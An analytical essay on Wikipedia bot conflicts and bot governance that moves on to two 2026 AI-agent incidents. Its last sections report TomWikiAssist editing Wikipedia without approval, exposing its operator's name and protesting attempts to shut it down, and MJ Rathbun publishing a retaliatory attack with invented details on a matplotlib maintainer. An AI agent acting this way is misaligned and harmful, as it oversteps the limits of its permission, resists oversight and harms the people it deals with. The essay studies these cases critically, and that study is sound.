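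The two teams counted reverts differently, which probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the Oxford finding that bots tend to revert each other in turn. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia. If one bot undoes another's edit on a page about Estonia, and a month later the second undoes the first's edit on a page about Niels Bohr, the pair gets an imbalance of 0 and a reciprocity of 1. Two bots that took equal turns reverting each other on a single page would get the same scores, although in this example neither bot has responded to the other on either page. Two bots that do the same task across Wikipedia will produce many such coincidences. Geiger and Halfaker counted each pair separately on each page, so they did not mistake these coincidences for replies.

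### A redirect that moved three times

Geiger and Halfaker then read individual cases in depth. They used trace ethnography, a method Geiger had developed with David Ribes, in which researchers take part in a site's community to learn to interpret its logs as experienced members do. Starting from a single revert, they looked up what text had changed, what else the two bots had been doing, what permission the bots had, what people had said about them on talk pages and which guidelines applied at the time. They picked cases at random from the extremes and the middle of both measurements, and added some they already knew about. They checked each other's interpretations and sometimes asked other volunteers.

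One case involved Xqbot and DarknessBot, which members of the Oxford team had given journalists as an example of bots in conflict. Both repaired redirects. A redirect is a page with no content of its own that sends readers to another page, as "Obama" leads to "Barack Obama". When an editor renames an article, the software leaves a redirect at the old title. If someone renames it again, readers who use the oldest title have to pass through two redirects. Bots look for these chains (A → B → C) and change the first link so that A leads straight to C.

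The article on relations between Japan and the United States originally had a hyphen in its title. Editors then disagreed for more than a year about the correct dash.

| Date | Editor | Change | Where the hyphenated title then led |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2008 | The Transhumanist, a human | Renamed the article with a longer dash | The title with the longer dash |
| 15 February 2009 | A second human | Added spaces around the dash | The unspaced title, then the spaced one |
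| Within five hours | Xqbot | Repaired the chain | The spaced title |
| 15 September 2009 | A third human | Removed the spaces | The spaced title, then the unspaced one |
| The same day | DarknessBot | Repaired the chain | The unspaced title |

DarknessBot's repair restored the exact text the redirect had before Xqbot edited it, so by the standard definition DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot. Within a few minutes, the same renaming produced 24 more reverts on other redirects to the article.

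Both bots were running identical code from the shared pywikibot framework. If Xqbot had found the second chain first, it would have made the same edit and reverted itself, and Tsvetkova and colleagues would have dropped the event because they excluded self-reverts. The episode therefore counted as a conflict only because the other bot found the chain first.

Even the humans were hardly fighting, since the last two renamings were seven months apart and each editor cited the style guide, which had apparently changed in between. Geiger and Halfaker describe the bots as collaborating to clean up after the humans. That is more accurate than "fighting", but it still implies a relationship between the bots, when each would have done the same thing if the other had never existed.

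### From cases to percentages

Close reading could show that some reverts were harmless, but not how many. To sort the rest, Geiger and Halfaker used edit summaries, the short notes that editors attach to their changes. English Wikipedia policy requires developers to program their bots to leave informative summaries. The researchers wrote more than 60 text patterns to recognise different kinds of work from these notes. They checked random samples of the edits each pattern matched, corrected patterns that caught the wrong edits, then returned to the reverts they still had not classified.

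Redirect repairs and work on links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. Some of the rest were routine updates to notices on locked pages. When an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice saying so, and another bot removes it when the lock expires. These reverts cluster at seven and thirty days after the notice goes up, the usual lengths of a lock.

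The researchers estimated an upper limit on real conflict by adding up the reverts they had identified as fights, those with the word "revert" in the summary, and those they could not classify. These made up 3.5% of the total, and they put the limit at 4%. They then kept only reverts made within 180 days of the original edit, on pages where the same pair of bots had clashed more than once. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%, as their confident estimate.

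The lower number is hard to reconcile with some of their other results. They report that identified bot fights made up 1.39% of the 244,793 reverts in English articles, or about 3,400. This is more than the 3,007 left in all seven languages after the final filter, so the filter must have removed many reverts that the researchers themselves had labelled as fights. This is probably because it discards any clash in which one bot undid another's work just once on each of many pages. One fight on their list was of this kind, a mass removal of unnecessary notices added by a bot that had since been blocked. The true share is therefore probably a little above 0.5%, though still far below what the press coverage implied.

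Both estimates also pool all sixteen years. Reverts between bots peaked in 2013, after the Oxford data ended, during a huge but harmless cleanup that accompanied the move to Wikidata. The share of real fights may therefore have been higher between 2001 and 2010 than over the whole period, especially since Geiger and Halfaker think conflict declined as Wikipedia's bot policies matured.

They acknowledge other limits. Both are primarily English speakers, so they could not examine the other six editions as closely. They looked only at edits that restored an earlier version exactly, and partial reverts could give different proportions. Their patterns may have misclassified some edits. Disputes about bots that never led to a revert are missing. Readers also have to trust that the ethnographers understood what they were reading, although the public records, code and samples make this easier to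 check than in most fieldwork.

A small later study, *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, supports them. Newcomb and Mangane, two students on a 2021 summer programme at the University of Minnesota, examined what four busy bots did on the English Wikipedia in the first three weeks of January 2019 and found no conflict between bots. AvicBot constantly reverted itself because its job was to update lists as pages joined and left them. In 93% of the cases where a human reverted an AnomieBot edit in an article, the person was undoing another human's edit, and the bot's small correction to that edit was removed with it. Newcomb and Mangane did find a malfunction in RonBot, which was wrongly listing footballers as having no declared position. They counted only reverts made within 24 hours, so they could not have seen the slower reverts that dominated the earlier data.

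### Four real clashes

Geiger and Halfaker did find bots that worked against each other. They described these cases using a typology that Hinds and Bailey had devised for teams whose members work in different places. Task conflict is about what to do. Two developers might disagree over whether Wikipedia should remove images that lack a copyright justification. Process conflict is about how to do it. The developers might agree to remove the images but disagree about what a proper justification looks like. Relationship conflict is about how people treat each other. One developer might be so angry with the other that he writes a bot to undo all of the other's edits. A log of reverts would look much the same in all three cases.

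Mathbot maintained 54 alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics. It wrote each link in a long form that gave the article's name twice, as in `[[Xenocrates|Xenocrates]]`. FrescoBot, which tidied link syntax across the encyclopedia, shortened these links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. The cycle lasted from April 2010 until October 2012 and produced 41 reverts. Nobody had wanted the longer links, and the developer fixed the problem after somebody raised it on a talk page.

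In July 2016, AnomieBot and CyberBot II made the same number of reverts in only four days, on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBot, which repairs broken references, restored the missing part, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 articles. After several editors complained, CyberBot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and posted an explanation.

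On 20 August 2009, editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". An administrator set CydeBot to move the articles but forgot to remove an old instruction on the new category's page to move articles back to the short name. RussBot followed that instruction and moved them all back, and CydeBot moved them again. RussBot's developer noticed, removed the instruction and suggested to CydeBot's developer how to avoid a repeat. Geiger and Halfaker first describe this case among the reverts that were not conflicts, but later count it as a bot fight and call it a process conflict.

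**Mathbot's lists.** While looking into the first case, the researchers found a much more serious dispute. Mathbot's lists also linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which help readers choose between articles with similar names. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, and several bots replaced them, but Mathbot restored them. Mathbot's developer insisted that mathematicians used the lists to coordinate their work and wanted the other developers to make an exception. They refused, arguing that working lists did not belong among the encyclopedia's articles. Dozens of people joined the debate, which ran to 17,500 words over two months, and some lost their tempers. In the end, Mathbot's public lists followed the guidelines and the mathematicians kept fuller lists in a separate part of the site.

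Applied to these cases, the typology needs two columns, because what the programs did and what the people wanted often diverged.

| Clash | Between the programs | Between the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Task | No disagreement |
| AnomieBot and CyberBot II | Task, because of a bug | No disagreement |
| RussBot and CydeBot | Process, after an administrator's slip | Agreed on the goal |
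| Mathbot and the link-repair bots | Task | Task, then process, and for some people relationship |

The first two rows are awkward for a literal reading of "a single unit". AnomieBot and CyberBot II conflicted for four days, although their developers agreed completely about what should happen to the references. A researcher who merged each bot with its developer would miss that the code was doing something its developer did not want, which is the most important fact about the case.

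A fight between bots can also have causes outside either assemblage. The RussBot clash began with an administrator who had not written or run either bot. A study confined to the two bots and their developers would have found competent people and working code, but not the cause of the clash.

### What corrected the mistake

Most of the correction requires no knowledge of individual developers. The time to revert and the share of unanswered reverts can both be computed from the log alone, and they should have been enough to cast doubt on the idea of a robot war.

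Explaining the redirect case requires more than the log, but not the developers' intentions in particular. The explanation is that human editors renamed an article, the style guide apparently changed, and the software handles old titles in a certain way. Knowing that Xqbot's operator wanted to repair redirects helps, but this is obvious from the repair. Most of the reverts in the dataset were chores like this, set off by people who had no connection with the bots.

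Developers matter more to the sorting by edit summary, because they wrote the summaries. Half a million reverts could be interpreted largely because developers had publicly explained, in advance, what each type of edit was for. This supports Geiger and Halfaker's advice, but they also warn that a summary records what the developer programmed the bot to report. CyberBot II, for example, kept labeling its edits as reference rescues while it was deleting references.

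The developers matter most in the few real clashes, where they explain how each one ended and, to some extent, how long it lasted. Mathbot and FrescoBot clashed for two and a half years because nobody noticed, while a developer who was watching his bot quickly stopped the category dispute. In every apparent conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedians had already found the problem and dealt with it. Geiger and Halfaker consider this a better measure of how well Wikipedia governs its bots than the number of conflicts, and only a study that includes people could discover it.

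The replication therefore strongly supports reading reverts in context, but gives weaker support to treating the bot and its developer as the right amount of context. That pair is about right for a minority of reverts and too narrow for most, which are explained by other editors and by Wikipedia's rules and software. Nobody tested the two claims separately by comparing a team that knows everything about the setting except the developers with a team that knows only the developers.

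The replication refuted only part of the Oxford paper. Tsvetkova and colleagues had argued that well-meant bots could fall into lasting conflict without anybody planning it, and this accurately describes Mathbot and FrescoBot. But they were wrong about how common such conflicts were, and they had no way to distinguish them from routine repairs.

### The case for studying machines as actors

Two years after the replication, Rahwan and colleagues cited Wikipedia's editing bots as an example of collective machine behaviour, one of three scales in their proposed science of machines. At the individual scale, researchers study one program, either in different situations or against other programs in the same situation. At the collective scale, they study how machines affect each other. At the hybrid scale, they study machines and people together, including how each changes the other's behaviour.

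At any scale, they propose asking four questions adapted from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. He asked what mechanism produces a behaviour, how the individual acquires it, what function it serves and how it evolved. For a machine, the answers to the last three usually involve people. A program acquires its behaviour when engineers write or train it, the behaviour persists if it suits somebody, and it spreads when developers copy each other's code.

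The redirect bots fit this scheme well. Their mechanism is a search for chains of redirects. They acquired it when their developers adopted pywikibot, and it has lasted because editors find it useful. The mechanism's history goes back to an early decision about how Wikipedia would handle alternative titles. Anyone who had asked all four questions about Xqbot and DarknessBot would have learned that they ran the same code for the same purpose, and would probably not have called their reverts a fight. The 2017 study went wrong, then, more by examining only how bots behaved towards each other than by treating them as actors.

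The Oxford researchers have since accepted much of the correction. In their 2024 review *Human-machine social systems*, an early version of *A new sociology of humans and machines*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues cite Geiger and Halfaker for the view that reverts between bots rarely indicate a direct conflict of opinion. They now describe most of these encounters as productive maintenance, or as reflections of conflicts between the bots' owners. In 2017 they had used Wikipedia's loose organisation to explain the fighting, but the review treats it as a strength. When the main anti-vandalism bot, ClueBot NG, went offline, a mixture of other bots, people with editing tools and people working by hand eventually caught up with the vandalism.

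Tsvetkova still treats machines as actors, but she also considers the people who create them. In LSE's *Society, AI and tech*, she says that treating simple AI as "a type of actor" lets social scientists apply theories and methods they already have. In *Social science can no longer ignore the social actions of intelligent machines*, Tsvetkova (2024) stresses how deeply machines are shaped by their creators' social and cultural surroundings.

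Her approach has a clear advantage when nobody planned the outcome. The review describes simulations in which pricing programs that learn by trial and error settled on anti-competitive prices without communicating with each other. Interviews with the sellers might reveal only that each had wanted to make money. To explain the high prices, a researcher has to study how the programs responded to one another. The same was true of AnomieBot and CyberBot II during their clash. One program's error triggered the other's repair, and a description of the two programs was enough to predict that the loop would continue until somebody intervened.

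Wikipedia's editors seem to agree with Geiger and Halfaker. An editor who objects to what a bot has done wants to argue with somebody, which the bot cannot do. The review cites a 2015 study by Clément and Guitton of how people reacted to bots that enforce the site's rules. Editors mostly criticised the rules and said less about the penalties. Tsvetkova and colleagues infer that people on Wikipedia see bots as extensions of their owners rather than as independent agents.

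## How Wikipedia makes operators answer for their bots: HagermanBot and TomWikiAssist

Wikipedia requires the person who runs a bot to apply for approval, answer questions about the bot and repair what it breaks. In December 2006, a dispute over a bot that signed other people's comments showed that much of this work isn't programming. In March 2026, an AI agent edited Wikipedia without approval and answered the complaints itself.

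### HagermanBot, December 2006

Editors comment on Wikipedia's discussion pages by editing them, as they would an article, and the page itself does not show who wrote which part. A guideline therefore asks people to end each comment with four tildes, which the software turns into a name and a time. Many people left them out, and a few volunteers added the missing details by hand, using a ready-made notice that the comment was unsigned. One of them, ZeroOne, once spent twenty minutes labelling eight comments. He suggested giving the job to a bot, but the discussion petered out.

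A user called Hagerman wrote such a bot anyway. Geiger, who reconstructed the story from Wikipedia's records, could not tell whether Hagerman had seen the suggestion. Hagerman applied for permission on 1 December. Tawker, who had just entered his own bot in the Arbitration Committee election, reviewed the request for the Bot Approvals Group. He asked for a demonstration and details of how the bot gathered its data, then approved it about a day later. No other editor took part. HagermanBot started work on 3 December, signed 790 comments that day and made just over 5,000 edits in the next five days.

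Editors soon complained. Some had meant to go back and sign, and found the instant notice embarrassing. Others did not want a bot altering messages on their personal talk pages. One editor, Sensemaker, signed comments by typing "-Sensemaker", which the bot did not recognise as a signature. After the bot had added its notice about a dozen times, Sensemaker asked Hagerman how to stop it. Hagerman agreed within ten minutes to make an exception and changed the code a quarter of an hour later. He soon changed it back because another editor, Fyslee, pointed out that a typed name does not show when somebody wrote the comment. Sensemaker protested in an unsigned comment, which the bot then signed.

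Sensemaker then appealed to the approvals group. Many people in the debate agreed that signatures were useful but disagreed about who needed to win the community's support. Hagerman's allies argued that the guideline already had that support, so anyone who disliked the bot should try to change the guideline. The critics replied that correcting every lapse was different from correcting a few, so Hagerman needed new agreement from the community. On 6 December an editor named Rich Farmbrough suggested that Hagerman was right about the guideline but should still let people opt out, because bots had to be "better behaved than people" if their operators wanted to avoid "botophobia". Hagerman accepted the suggestion the next day.

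Giving the task to a bot removed some useful leeway. Volunteers had sometimes labelled unsigned comments days or weeks late, so a forgetful editor usually had time to return and sign. A person could also have recognised "-Sensemaker" as a signature and left the comment alone, but the bot needed an exact definition of a signature.

Poor design caused some of the trouble. A short delay and a broader definition of a signature would have dealt with several complaints without any debate about principles. But the editor Rory096, who called the bot "a great concept", still thought it should sign only for people who had asked it to. Fixing the code would not have resolved that objection, which supports Geiger's view that the dispute was about handing enforcement to a machine.

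Hagerman's programming alone could not have settled the dispute. He also answered complaints, reversed himself twice and defended the bot by pointing to its approval. When somebody asked in January 2007 who had given him the right to do this, he linked to the approval page and invited the person to opt out. The opt-out list became his best defence because it ended the nuisance for anyone who minded and made it harder to argue that the bot violated editors' rights. A researcher with only the bot's edits could see its treatment of Sensemaker change from one day to the next, but would have to read Hagerman's conversations to learn why.

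Farmbrough also turned the compromise into a general tool, the tag `{{nobots}}`, which an editor can place on a page to ask bots to leave it alone. The tag works only if the bot's developer has written code that checks for it. HagermanBot began supporting the tag on 18 December. Another operator, AzaToth, wrote a 75-line function to check for the tag, and other developers cut it to four lines and translated it into several programming languages. The approvals group never required every bot to honour the tag, but it eventually rejected some requests from operators who offered no way to opt out.

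### From application to block

Wikipedia holds bots to high standards because they can edit far faster than people, receive less scrutiny for each edit and can do severe damage if they malfunction. Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, sets out the following process:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot. Its name should make clear that it is automated, and its user page must identify the operator's own account.
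2. The operator files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run and how fast it will edit. The request should link to discussions showing that other editors want the task done. Applicants should be editors in good standing who have experience of similar work.
3. Anyone may comment. The approvals group, whose members are experienced volunteers with technical skills, usually allows a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
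4. If the group approves the task, an editor with the power to change account rights marks the account as a bot. A completely new task usually needs a new request.
5. While the bot runs, its operator must answer questions promptly and politely and repair any damage. Operators should not use the bot's account to reply.
6. Any administrator may block an account that performs automated tasks without approval. The approvals group can also revoke permission that an operator has abused.

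In *Bots, bespoke code, and the materiality of software platforms*, Geiger (2014) describes taking his own bot through this process. He had to describe the program in writing that other people could understand and judge. The group thought his proposed editing rate was too high, so he lowered it. Developers can describe a bot's edits in advance much more easily when it follows simple rules than when its task needs judgement. The policy bars unsupervised bots from most changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, because their developers can rarely foresee every mistake.

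HagermanBot's approval exposed a weakness in the process. One reviewer agreed to it within a day, and many of the people affected learned about the bot when it signed their comments. The policy now includes a warning that agreement among a few people on a quiet page has often led to controversy, and the group often asks operators to notify people a task may affect.

Wikipedia cannot force an operator to repair damage, but it can block the bot and sanction the operator's own account. That is a serious threat to someone who has edited for years and wants to continue, but probably a weak one to an outsider who has never edited under their own account.

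### Bots that run on somebody's own computer

Even after a bot is approved, its program runs outside Wikipedia's servers. Geiger uses the term "bespoke code" for software that runs alongside a platform and changes how it works without being part of it. Wikipedia depends heavily on such code, which he estimated at more than six million lines, at least ten times as much as the official software behind the site. Besides bots, it includes editing tools and the small scripts that produce notices such as "citation needed". Users often assume that a bot's work is a built-in feature, which frustrates the people who keep the bot running.

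Geiger's bot, AfDStatBot, followed the discussions in which editors decide whether to delete articles. It ran on a desktop computer in his apartment in Washington and recorded 23,240 articles proposed for deletion. On 1 June 2009, he had to clear the apartment after a breakup, and he unplugged the computer. Nothing was wrong with the code, and he had backups, but he had finished the thesis for which he built the bot and never restarted it. Someone else later wrote a better one.

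Losing a more important bot can affect the whole site. In January 2011 the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG made 13.7% of all reverts. When the volunteer-run servers that hosted it failed for days at a time that spring, editors took almost twice as long to remove unwanted material.

Geiger argues that his own bot, AfDStatBot, would have been "a different thing entirely" if he had run the same code on a shared server, with the same effects on Wikipedia. This is hard to accept, because the people who used its statistics would have noticed no difference until he moved out and the bot stopped. His story does support the more modest claim that a bot's operator can explain why it stopped when its code and edits don't show the reason.

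Administrators can block a bot's account, but they cannot inspect or alter a program that runs on somebody else's computer, and the policy only encourages most operators to publish their code. Operators can change their bots at any time, and Wikipedia relies on them to keep the changes within the tasks it has approved.

### Bots in open-source projects

Other communities also give bots names and public roles. In *When Bots Join the Team*, Shi and Gong (2026) compared 2,991 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, before and after each project adopted its first bot. They measured conflict by counting "cascades", chains of edits in which contributors overwrote lines that someone else had recently changed. In the year after adoption, the average rate of cascades fell from 0.64 to 0.23 per month of a contributor's activity. The same people also worked together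 more consistently from month to month.

Projects where bots took part in more discussions had fewer cascades. This association disappeared once Shi and Gong accounted for how regularly the same people worked together and how much they specialised. They conclude that predictable bots can reduce conflict by helping people organise their work.

Shi and Gong acknowledge that the study cannot show that bots caused the change, because every project in it adopted a bot. Conflict had been rising before adoption and might have fallen anyway. In the year before adoption, 2,383 projects had enough human activity to calculate a cascade rate, compared with 2,868 in the year after. Several hundred projects were probably new or dormant at first, and becoming active could by itself have made their contributors overlap more.

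The results also make it harder to treat a bot and its developer as one unit. Projects whose bots often addressed people by name had fewer cascades, but Shi and Gong attribute this naming largely to the projects' use of Mergify, a bot that merges approved changes and whose standard messages mention reviewers. Mergify's developers wrote those messages for thousands of strangers, while each project's maintainers decided whether to use the bot. A researcher would need to ask the developers about the wording and the maintainers about why the bot was there. Shi and Gong did not measure whether anyone answered complaints, so their study does not test Wikipedia's rules about answering them. They also limit their claims to bots that follow fixed rules and regard any extension to AI agents as conjecture.

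### TomWikiAssist, March 2026

TomWikiAssist was an AI agent that used Anthropic's language model Claude and OpenClaw, a framework that lets a model act on its own. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent. He told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). He told the news site 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent "could probably do a decent job of adding it". Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) repeats that explanation and adds, citing the agent's blog, that the agent picked the articles and published its changes without human approval.

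The agent wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that on 6 March, volunteers who check new articles flagged its work as machine-written. When an editor contacted it, the agent replied that it was an AI. It also added a statement to its user page that began "This account is operated by an AI agent" and said it would "take responsibility" for checking the accuracy and sources of everything it added. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits under the name Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot, according to ForkLog.

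A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page. Within a week Lebleu returned to the agent's talk page to ask what it had been meant to do. The agent's long answer included what it said was its operator's full name, which nobody had asked for. It later posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, partly because the editor had tried to shut it down by technical means. It asked uninvolved editors to take the matter to the administrators, since the block prevented it from doing so. It then lost access to the talk page as well.

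The agent also blogged under the name clawtom. On 12 March, in *The Interrogation*, clawtom (2026) accepted the block as fair but portrayed the editors' questions as hostile. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a passage where the agent lists three of its articles and writes, "I chose them".

Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the efforts to identify the agent's operator. He also told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about what had happened. This doesn't establish, as Gizmodo claims, that the agent was only acting like a person at its owner's request, because Jacobs didn't say for certain that he made the suggestion, and suggesting the topic would not have determined what the posts argued. But the posts aren't clear evidence of what the agent would do unprompted either. Editors also traced one change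 in the agent's behavior to an edit its operator had made to its code. Someone who read only the agent's side of the exchange would probably have credited the agent with the new behavior.

### When the agent answers the complaints

The agent, writing as clawtom, attributed the problem to Wikipedia's policies, which it said "assume a person". It wrote that Jacobs had set a direction while it had made the specific choices, and that this division of labour did not match any role Wikipedia was designed to handle. This is only partly right. Jacobs closely fits the role of operator, since he gave the agent its instructions and set it running. Operators are not expected to choose individual edits under the bot policy, which defines bots as programs that generally need no further human decisions after launch. Hagerman, for example, did not choose which 790 comments his bot would sign on its first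 day.

But Hagerman could state the rule the bot would use to choose, and other editors could object to it. The approvals group could have predicted almost nothing from an instruction to work on interesting articles. Writing articles also depends on context far more than correcting spelling does. Jacobs would have struggled to write an acceptable application even if he had wanted to follow the process.

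The agent also objected to being asked whether its owner had told it to edit. According to Gizmodo, it called this "a question about agency" and not one about policy. But the question was ordinary under the bot policy, which requires the user page to identify the operator. TomWikiAssist's page named an AI agent as the operator, leaving the human out of the one place editors would expect to find him.

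The policy asks for an account but does not require a legal name. Other editors knew Hagerman by his username, which was enough because he kept answering under it. With TomWikiAssist they had a full name, but the agent might have invented it. Wikipedia also has strict rules against revealing people's identities, and The Wikipedian points out that it was unclear whether any human was responsible for disclosing the name. The full name was therefore less useful than a pseudonym whose owner replied.

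TomWikiAssist did partly answer for itself. It disclosed what it was when an editor contacted it, and it answered a question about its purpose at length, which is more than many new human editors do. But answering a complaint matters mainly because it can lead to a change. Hagerman could give Sensemaker an exemption because he controlled the code. TomWikiAssist could have promised to change, but that would not have stopped Jacobs from giving it new instructions or replacing it. It also had little standing to lose. The agent conceded some of this in its post, writing that Wikipedia's procedures assume someone who persists from one session to the next.

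Volunteers spotted TomWikiAssist, an unapproved bot, and blocked it. Wikipedia's defences worked to that extent, but the negotiation that usually follows failed. The argument with TomWikiAssist led to a complaint against an editor and some blog posts, whereas the earlier argument over HagermanBot led to a better bot and a convention that other developers adopted, because the person who could change the bot took part.

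Some editors suspected that a human was pretending to be an AI agent. One of them observed that Wikipedia would have to respond the same way in either case. That seems right for the block, but the difference matters for any later agreement, because a human impostor could at least have kept a promise.

### The rule of 20 March 2026

When TomWikiAssist was editing, Wikipedia already had a narrower rule about language models. A guideline adopted the previous November said that editors should not use them "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but it did not specify what people could do with existing articles. Since mid-February, editors had also been debating how to protect the site from AI agents. That debate was already under way when TomWikiAssist arrived, as Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* notes.

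On 20 March the English Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule that Lebleu proposed. Quartz reports a vote of 40 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Lebleu told Adair that the rule was a response to both people and AI agents, and that an agent could "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a larger scale than a human editor could.

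Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept some of them after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance.

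Under the rule, editors no longer have to decide whether Jacobs or the agent chose an article, because the text is forbidden either way. The exception for improving one's own writing requires somebody to review the model's suggestions, so a human can answer for each of these edits. But the rule covers only articles, and much of the trouble with TomWikiAssist took place on its talk page. There, editors must still rely on the bot policy, including its instruction that operators should not reply through a bot's account.

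Both rules are hard to enforce against an agent that does not disclose what it is. On 19 March, the day before the new rule, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It was changing a range of articles through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes, and it ignored warnings. It stopped editing and administrators blocked it, but it never explained itself or named an operator. The new guideline also cautions against sanctions based on writing style alone, because some people write like language models. An agent that edits slowly, cites real sources and says nothing about itself might therefore pass for a human volunteer, and nobody would look for its operator.

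## The MJ Rathbun incident: an agent that attacked a maintainer, and the person who ran it

In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same framework as TomWikiAssist, whose operator later spoke to reporters under his own name. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed silent for about six days, then came forward anonymously. Most of what is known about the operator's part in this assemblage therefore comes from the operator, who had good reason to play it down.

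### A refused code change

The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, free charting software with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) explains that poor AI-written code had been taking up the volunteers' time, so the project required a human who understood the code to be involved in every submission.

On 10 February, MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster, from a ten-day-old GitHub account. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), compiled three days later from the public discussion, records that the agent reported a 36% cut in the time one operation took. The maintainers had labelled the task a "good first issue" to keep it for newcomers to learn on. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and had spent longer describing it than coding it would have taken. He closed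 the submission because the agent's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and the task was for humans. Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, wrote that the project expected whoever ran an agent to review its code.

Within about 40 minutes of the refusal, the agent published a blog post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it in the discussion. The agent had found seven speed improvements among Shambaugh's own contributions, and it called him a hypocrite. It attributed his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple". It also used personal information from elsewhere on the web and presented invented details as fact. It apologised later on 11 February, then kept submitting code to other projects. The maintainers eventually decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

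Shambaugh published his account on 12 February, and the press covered it within a day. Ars Technica reported in its headline that "an AI agent published a hit piece on someone by name", and PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* described a bot that had retaliated. Other outlets were more careful. The Register put "seemingly" in its headline, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, added "allegedly". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* noted that the public information didn't show whether MJ Rathbun was an agent acting on its own or a person pretending to be one.

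### What the operator disclosed

The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, and Shambaugh reproduced long extracts. The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from their own files, and gave the agent its own accounts, so they had evidently thought about what it might do to them.

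OpenClaw works with any company's language model, as *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) explains. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything the agent did. Shambaugh had publicly asked which model was running, but the extracts don't name any. Outsiders therefore cannot test how the same model responds to the same refusal.

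The operator told the agent to set itself timed reminders to look for mentions of its account, find projects, propose changes and answer comments. They also told it to blog often, so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. This is why the agent had a blog where it could publish an attack. The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?"

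In their statement, the operator said that when the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was therefore bringing at least some of its decisions to a human, who sent them back. This admission is easier to believe than the operator's denials because it makes the operator look worse.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. One sentence in the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator probably left out a "not", since the clauses on either side are both denials. The operator said that after the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only "you should act more professional".

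The agent gave a different version in a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes. It said it had been advised to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing", and agreed that this advice came after the attack. But it also said that MJ, the agent itself, had deployed it, and Shambaugh advises readers not to rely on the comment.

| Part of the assemblage | The operator's account | Other evidence |
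|---|---|---|
| Framework | OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine | The agent had already identified itself as an OpenClaw agent. Only the operator mentions the virtual machine. |
| Models | Several companies' models in turn | None |
| Persona file | The text of one version | The agent's blog carried the same text without the last lines, but the operator could post there too. |
| Schedule | Timed reminders for almost everything | The account was active at regular intervals, day and night. |
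| Messages | A few words at a time | The agent recalled advice after the attack, in different words. |
| The attack | Neither ordered nor read in advance | Indirect evidence only |

### The persona file

An OpenClaw agent's character and standing instructions are in a text file called SOUL.md. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the framework automatically adds this file to the model's prompt on every turn. A line that the operator wrote on the first day can therefore affect a reply weeks later, while the operator is asleep. The agent can also edit the file, so the operator may not have written a given line.

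OpenClaw's standard version begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." MJ Rathbun's began "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The standard advice to have opinions had become "Have strong opinions". Other lines told the agent "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and to push back if humans or other AIs tried to intimidate it. Shambaugh finds it easy to see how these instructions led the agent to write a rant about someone who had turned down its code. He was most struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get past a model's safety training.

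The file makes the attack less surprising but did not determine it. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file also included the instruction "Don't be an asshole", which the attack plainly broke. HagermanBot's code specified exactly which comments the bot would sign, whereas MJ Rathbun's file only made some responses more likely, and the model still had to reconcile conflicting instructions. Another project, PySCF, also flagged the account that week, but Shambaugh knew of no second attack. The effect of the altered lines is guesswork without a test that gives the same agent the standard file and the same refusal.

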